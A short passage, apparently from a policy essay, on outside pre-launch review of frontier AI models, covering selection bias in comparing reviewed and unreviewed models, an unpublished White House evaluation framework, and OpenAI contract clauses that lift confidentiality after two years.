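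Comparing incidents involving reviewed and unreviewed models would be misleading, because developers probably seek more review for the riskiest models. The FDA's record has the same problem. For minor updates, developers could avoid it by randomly choosing which ones get an outside review before launch and which get one shortly afterwards, but this would be hard to justify for a dangerous model.

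Government criteria would need to be public too. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether a release met its standards.

Some of the missing history may eventually become public. One of OpenAI's sample contract clauses lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. Starting in 2027, evaluators with that clause in their contracts could publish some of what they and OpenAI shared with each other in 2025.
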